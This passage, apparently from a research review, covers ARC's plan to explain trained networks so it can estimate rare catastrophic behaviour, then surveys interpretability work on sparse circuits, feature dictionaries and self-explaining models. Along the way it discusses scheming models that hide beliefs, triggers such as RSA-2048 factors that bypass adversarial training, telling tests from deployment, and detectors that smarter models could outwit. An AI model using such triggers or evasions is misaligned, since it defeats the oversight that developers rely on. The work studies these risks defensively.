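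Some facts, such as the outputs of a randomly chosen function, have no simpler explanation, so the explainer would have to list them. But Christiano expects that a model capable of misalignment contains machinery for planning, memory and inference. That machinery's behavior is a fact about computation, so it needs a reason.

### What the reply settles and what it moves

The separation removes the worst of the arbitrariness. In 2025, only a scoring rule that nobody had written would have stopped an explainer from accepting good behavior as a brute fact. Now the explainer must always derive the model's behavior, and can accept only facts about the world outside the model as brute. This also gives Matolcsi's commenter a point that the earlier argument lacked, which is that an explanation covering everything training built will cover scheming without any special preference for finding it.

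It also mostly solves the gravity problem. The theory isn't in the model's weights, so the part of the explainer that follows the weights doesn't need to search for it. The part that learns about the data could find it by chance, but that part would use methods and data much like the model's own. If training didn't find the theory, a similar search using similar compute probably wouldn't spend unlimited time on it.

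These answers depend on ARC being able to record all the structure that training adds, which it cannot yet do for any realistic network. Matolcsi objected to explaining everything a model learns in pretraining mainly because the task was daunting, and the new plan requires it.

Christiano says that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model, which is a smaller version of the capacity allocation problem. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, which he thinks will include at least everything the model could have learned about its environment. This makes the phrase "as much as the model has learned" testable, which it wasn't before.

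Some facts barely affect the loss but could still matter a great deal. For example, a clue that distinguishes a test from real use might appear in one document in ten million. A model could learn this clue while a separate learner with a stronger preference for simplicity leaves it out. If the preference is weaker, the learner could start to absorb facts about the model that ought to have reasons. Christiano's argument rules out the extreme case, in which the learner absorbs all of $M$, but doesn't settle how strong the preference should be.

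Simplicity doesn't help with hired guards, because "Competent people usually do what someone pays them to do" is simple and true, so ARC's method would presumably accept it, but it applies just as well to people hired to fake the pictures. Christiano agreed with Matolcsi that in the related case, where an AI builds another AI, neither the developers nor the first AI will know whether the new system is aligned. He said that ARC can offer AIs doing research the same alignment techniques it offers human researchers, but that the plan doesn't promise that every later system will be aligned. That limits what ARC claims, but it doesn't settle how far an explanation may rely on goals.

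The catastrophe detector no longer has to direct the explainer's budget, but it is still needed to define the event whose probability the estimator calculates. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could find catastrophic outputs that the detector does not flag.

Christiano admits that this area has had less attention than the rest of the plan, but he feels fairly good about it. He expects that if ARC fails, it will also fail to explain networks in well-defined environments such as a Python interpreter, where these questions about data don't arise. He therefore thinks ARC is right to start there, and that it could test the part about data fairly quickly afterward.

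### Estimating from samples of the world

Even with a perfect account of the model, an estimator also needs information about the likely inputs. Wu and colleagues' estimators for random networks use inputs from a known formula, and they list inputs available only as samples as one of the key challenges. Winer described some early ideas on this problem in his June 2026 overview for ARC.

In Winer's simplest example, the input is a single number $x$ drawn from a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown center. The goal is to estimate the average of $f(x)$, where $f$ is the model. With $T$ samples, one method runs the model on each and averages the outputs. Winer's alternative uses the samples only to estimate the center, then calculates the average of $f$ over the whole curve mechanistically. The squared error of both methods shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, but the second method has a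 smaller constant.

A standard calculation shows how much better. When $T$ is large,

$$\frac{\text{squared error after fitting the curve}}{\text{squared error of plain averaging}} \approx \mathrm{Corr}(x, f(x))^2,$$

which is less than 1 unless $f$ is a straight line. Suppose the spread is 1, the true center is 0, and $f$ returns 1 when $x$ is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The correct average is about 0.00135. With 10,000 samples, plain averaging is typically off by 27 percent, because only 13 or 14 samples land above 3. Fitting the curve brings the typical error down to about 3 percent. Plain averaging would need almost 70 times as many samples to do as well.

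The advantage grows for rarer events. For values above 6, which occur about once in a billion draws, the fitted curve is still accurate to within about 6 percent. But this holds only if the data follow a bell curve. If one input in a million came from some other source and was always above 6, the true rate would be about a thousand times higher, and 10,000 samples would have only a 1 percent chance of including one. Winer says that ARC would need some prior assumption about the distribution. He suggests that for realistic inputs this could be a generative network with unknown parameters, which would be much more flexible than a bell curve.

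Learning from samples seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones. Winer defends using samples by arguing that gradient descent has pushed the model hard to look good to people, possibly by fooling them, while nothing has pushed nature to do so. Nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so it seems safe to count examples instead. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the data. He says that ARC has spent very little time on these problems, but that they now look like a series of bounded technical questions.

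Matolcsi's third post, *Low probability estimation*, which shares its title with Hilton's talk, gives a harder example. Suppose an explanation reveals that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. The developers can afford to check 10,000 prompts, and each property turns up in two of them. If the three are independent, all of them occur together with probability

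$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3 = 8\times10^{-12}.$$

If the same rude people write all three kinds of prompt, the figure could be as high as 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. We can't tell from the model's weights which figure is right, because the correlation depends on the people who write the prompts.

ARC's position was that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model has learned about the correlation. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but it means the estimates may not be much use for predicting ordinary misbehavior, since a model has probably not learned how often people will provoke it. They would matter more for a scheming model that calculates the odds of its chosen signal appearing. But then the task is to extract a belief the model is hiding, which is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC started with.

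Developers could avoid having to predict real inputs by searching for bad ones. In ARC's scheme, one process looks for a distribution of inputs on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, while another trains the model to lower it. Matolcsi illustrates a gap in this scheme with an old example of Christiano's. A model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers, and then cause a catastrophe. Someone will presumably factor the number one day. Until then, the correct factors have almost no chance of appearing in any distribution developers can write down. The estimated chance of catastrophe could therefore be negligible and correct, and training to lower it would not remove the dangerous behavior. ARC acknowledged the problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

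### The odds

Matolcsi and Christiano have both put numbers on their views, though the numbers refer to different things.

| Source of the estimate | Odds | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Matolcsi, 2025 | About 0% | ARC's ambitious plan works |
| ARC staff, according to Matolcsi, 2025 | 10–20% | ARC's ambitious plans succeed |
| Christiano, August 2026 | About 10% | ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete |
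| Christiano, August 2026 | Below 50% | Explaining what a network does is not much harder than finding the network |

Matolcsi admitted that his figure might sound overconfident, but he gave a practical reason for not raising it out of caution: the stakes are so high that even a small probability would have obliged him to go back to work at ARC. Still, he thought there was a decent chance that ARC would produce some useful technique along the way. His estimate predates the plan to explain everything a model learns. When Christiano described the new plan to him in 2026, Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly.

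*Returning to ARC* defines the goals behind the 10 percent. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. Separating data from computation is one of these three requirements, and the estimate also includes a deadline. If there were a 45 percent chance that explanations are findable, the 10 percent estimate would imply about a 22 percent chance that everything else goes right, including ARC working out the method in time. Christiano thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of AI taking control from people. After allowing for the likelihood of failure and adding some smaller benefits, he expects ARC's next few years of work to cut that risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

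The two men may disagree about whether the work is worth doing because one gives it a 10 percent chance of success and the other a near-zero chance, but both would learn a lot from the same experiment. Matolcsi wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if one method explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that he would then have some hope for networks trained on real data.

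## Other ways to gain understanding during training

Researchers outside ARC already have working methods that give some understanding of a network during training, or that use gradient descent to find explanations. OpenAI has trained models with so few connections that people can trace them. Several groups have built dictionaries of a network's internal features and followed them from one saved copy of the network to the next. Others have trained language models to describe what happens inside them. These methods show what partial understanding requires and how researchers can measure it, though nobody designed them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

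### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the network to make it easier to understand. They trained transformers to predict Python code, and after every gradient step they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections is less likely to take part in many unrelated calculations.

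The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they used gradient descent to choose which parts of the network to keep, minimizing a loss that combined task errors and the number of parts kept. They froze all other parts at their average values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well.

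One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Python accepts `'hello'` and `"hello"` but not a mixture. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in four steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is active on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
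3. The same attention step copies the second neuron's value from the opening mark to the current position.
4. If the copied value is positive, the network predicts a double mark. If it is negative, it predicts a single mark.

Some made-up numbers show why the text inside the string hardly matters. Attention turns a score $s$ into a weight proportional to $e^s$. If the opening mark scores 8 and 19 other tokens score 0, the opening mark's share of the attention is

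$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+19} \approx 0.994.$$

If the second neuron is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the copied value is about +0.99 or −0.99.

This circuit does the task almost perfectly when everything else is frozen. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), deleting its few connections makes the whole model fail at the task.

However, the method explains a different model from the one a company would otherwise train. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations (the intermediate numbers at each layer). They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar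 edit for another task had a weaker effect. The experiment shows that the models share a usable signal, but it doesn't show that the rest of their calculations match, and the dense model had only four layers.

### Updating a dictionary as the network changes

Dictionary methods leave the network as it is. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that approximates the activations at one layer as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

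$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a fixed offset, and each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature. The strengths $f_i(x)$ are mostly zero. Gradient descent adjusts the dictionary of features to make the approximation accurate while using few features at a time. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

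A dictionary can be updated while the network trains, much as ARC wants to update its advice. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much work this saves on Pythia-410M, an open model with 154 public checkpoints (copies saved during training). They trained the first dictionary on 300 million tokens. Each later one started from the dictionary before it and needed only 5 to 15 million. The last dictionary behaved much like one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, and its training converged much faster.

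Reusing the previous dictionary is therefore much cheaper if someone wants one for every checkpoint. The published schedule lists 57 checkpoints, which gives these totals in millions of tokens:

$$300 + (4\times5) + (52\times15) = 1{,}100 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 57\times300 = 17{,}100.$$

But someone who cares only about the finished network needs just one dictionary. If training it from scratch takes 300 million tokens, that is less than a third of the tokens used for the whole series. The experiment supports ARC's hope that small updates can keep an explanation current, but not the stronger claim that following the network through training reduces the compute needed to find the final explanation.

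Xu and colleagues explain the savings with a bound on how much the activations can change in one training step. If $\eta$ is the step size, and $G$ and $L$ are upper bounds on the size of the gradient and on how strongly the activations respond to the weights, then the change is at most about $\eta L G$. This resembles Christiano's condition that each training step should require only a small change to the explanation. But the bound limits changes in activations rather than explanations, and only over one step, while later checkpoints in the schedule are thousands of steps apart. In one of the models the team tried, almost all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which disrupted the tracking.

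Another approach is to learn one dictionary for many checkpoints. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this for 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens. For a given piece of text, each feature has the same strength at every checkpoint but a separate direction at each one. The shared dictionary described the individual checkpoints about as well as separate dictionaries did. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their directions before and after that point were almost at right angles.

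A feature's history during training can help show how much it matters. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints and matched features that responded to the same text. In Pythia-410M, they found 49 long-lived features, 29 of which were already present at step 1,000. Removing all 49 from the finished model raised its loss by about 0.75 bits per token, compared with 0.2 bits for a similar number of equally broad features with shorter histories. The difference was less certain in a smaller model.

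These features still changed direction after step 1,000. When Stecher and colleagues put the early directions back into the final dictionary, the loss rose by about 0.88 bits, more than when they removed the features. An early explanation would therefore need constant updating even if its features kept the same meaning.

### Teaching a model to describe itself

Gradient descent can also produce explanations in English. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing tools to collect facts about the inside of a finished language model, then trained a copy of the model to state those facts. They also trained other models to explain the same one, to see whether a model can explain itself better than others can. Most of their comparisons used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3-8B.

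They set three tasks:

- **Describing activity.** The explainer gets a set of activations, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and describes the text that produces them. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" all activate a feature, a good description is "city names".
- **Predicting the effect of a swap.** The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the model's answer will change, and to what.
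- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** The model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint. The explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

To score a description, another language model uses it to predict where in a text the activity will be high. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activity. For the other tasks, the score is the share of predictions that are completely right.

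| Task | Model under study | Same model explains | Other model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing activity | Llama | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Effect of a swap | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Effect of a swap | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of a hint | Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Effect of a hint | Qwen | 62.7% | 14.6% |

Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.13 at describing Llama-3.1-8B's activity. First training a map between the two models' activations raised its score to 0.34. Llama-3.1-8B's advantage at describing its own activity therefore seems to come partly from already using the same internal format.

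The hint task, which used a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, is an exception. Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself, and Llama had scored slightly higher before its training, at 21 percent. Li and colleagues still count this as evidence for an advantage, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. But a developer needs the best explanation of one particular model, which for Llama came from Qwen.

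This method explains the model that would have been trained anyway, since the original stays fixed and only the copy changes. But it starts after training, so it has no record of how the structure formed.

### Predicting what nobody has tried

The sparse models give the best example of an explanation that predicts behavior on new kinds of input. One circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

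Averaging is a poor way to count brackets. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one in ten averages 0.1, so the circuit gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit should wrongly predict one closing bracket. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make it wrongly predict two. Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and found them in the complete sparse model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

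ARC would need to turn such a prediction into a rate, which requires knowing how often people write long lists and how the rest of the network affects the answer. The circuit leaves out most of the network, and even the parts it includes have other uses. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only 9 of which are used for the task. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and supporting parts add 1,217 more.

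*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains weights one at a time, which is a step toward explaining the whole network. It reports that this works for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models. But an estimator would also need to account for what these weights do together.

A dictionary provides even less information about untested inputs, because finding out which features are active requires running the network on the input. It describes the activations at a layer without explaining how they arise from the weights. It also leaves a lot out. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the dictionary missed 52 percent of the variation in activations even before the network's further training began. Better dictionaries preserve most of a model's performance. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025)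 used dictionaries shared between two or three checkpoints, whose approximations mostly raised the loss by less than 0.3 bits per token. An increase of 0.3 bits is roughly equivalent to giving each correct token 18 percent less probability. This error is small for ordinary text, but it could hide the cause of a failure that occurs once in a billion uses.

Models trained to explain themselves make predictions about experiments nobody has run, but they were completely right less than two thirds of the time on both prediction tasks. Their predictions also rely on new cases resembling the labeled examples they learned from, which Winer's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids.

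### How the costs grow

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability. Training a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would therefore take between $3 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The sparse model also needs extra compute every time someone uses it, whereas ARC wants to leave the model itself unchanged.

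Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but the team doesn't expect them ever to match dense ones, and it is unclear whether the efficiency ratio between the two stays constant as models grow. At a fixed number of nonzero weights, making the network larger improved its predictions and shrank its circuits, but the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Interpreting the circuits took about one researcher-day for each of the three the team studied closely.

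Dictionaries take far less compute. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, so the 1.1 billion used for the whole series of dictionaries is less than half a percent, though that covers only one of the model's 24 layers. The compute also depends on how often the dictionary is updated and how many features it needs. Ge and colleagues say that the memory and compute for a shared dictionary grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) illustrates why these requirements are hard to reduce. A dictionary trained only on the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M failed on early ones, while one that covered all of training needed extra parameters for each checkpoint.

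Collecting labels is the main burden of self-explanation. Llama reached 71 percent of its final score on feature descriptions after training on 1,024 labeled features per layer, or 0.8 percent of the data. Qwen reached only 35 percent of its final score with the same amount. Self-explanation is therefore a low-effort way to extend a set of labels, but someone first has to build a dictionary and label part of it. These experiments used a few fixed model sizes, so they can't show how many labels a much larger model would need.

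### When a better score isn't a better explanation

For a sparse model, the score is the size of the circuit that can do a task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proxy for understanding, and that freezing the rest of the model at its average values is an imperfect test of whether the circuit is right. Some nodes have one clear role in the task but also respond to unrelated things in other code. A smaller circuit may therefore be easier to read but misleading about what its parts do elsewhere.

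Dictionaries have a more serious version of this problem, because they are usually scored on how well they reproduce activations, whether or not the network uses those activations. Suppose a layer has two independent signals, one with a variance of 100 that affects nothing later on and one with a variance of 1 that determines the answer. A description that keeps only the large signal reproduces 99 percent of the variation and scores far better than one that keeps only the small signal, even though the first loses the answer and the second predicts it perfectly.

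Something similar happens in real models. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven language models into components at eight checkpoints each, using four standard methods other than SAEs. They kept 73 percent of the components when choosing them to reproduce the activations, but only 6.6 percent when choosing them to preserve the model's predictions. This smaller set missed about 96 percent of the variation in the activations, but the model's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The remaining components might still matter for inputs outside the test data.

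A dictionary's score can also stay stable while the network changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* kept one dictionary fixed while a model went through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The share of variation the dictionary missed rose only from 52 to 54 percent, although about 28 percent of the active features changed. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models through five rounds of training on generated text and found that old dictionaries became steadily less accurate. It warns that training a dictionary further can restore its ability to reproduce activations without making its features as useful for interpretation as before.

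English labels for features can also score well without describing anything the model learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high scores for automatic descriptions of features in a GPT-2 model with random weights, which has learned nothing. The descriptions may be correct about which words activate a feature, but they can't be evidence of a mechanism that training built. The features also did not reappear when the researchers retrained the dictionary from a different random start, so retraining the dictionary is a useful extra check.

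When Li and colleagues trained models to produce such labels, the loss rewarded the models for matching the labels even where the labels were wrong. The researchers examined 100 descriptions with the lowest possible agreement score and attributed only 27 percent of the failures to the explainer. Most of the others came from bad labels, inconsistent scoring or features that were rarely active. Llama's descriptions predicted the activity of new features slightly better than the official labels did, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.43.

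The swap and hint tasks are safer in this respect because their labels record what the model did. A higher score on new examples means better predictions, at least for similar examples. But if a dangerous mechanism never affects the experiments used for training, the explainer gets no reward for describing it.
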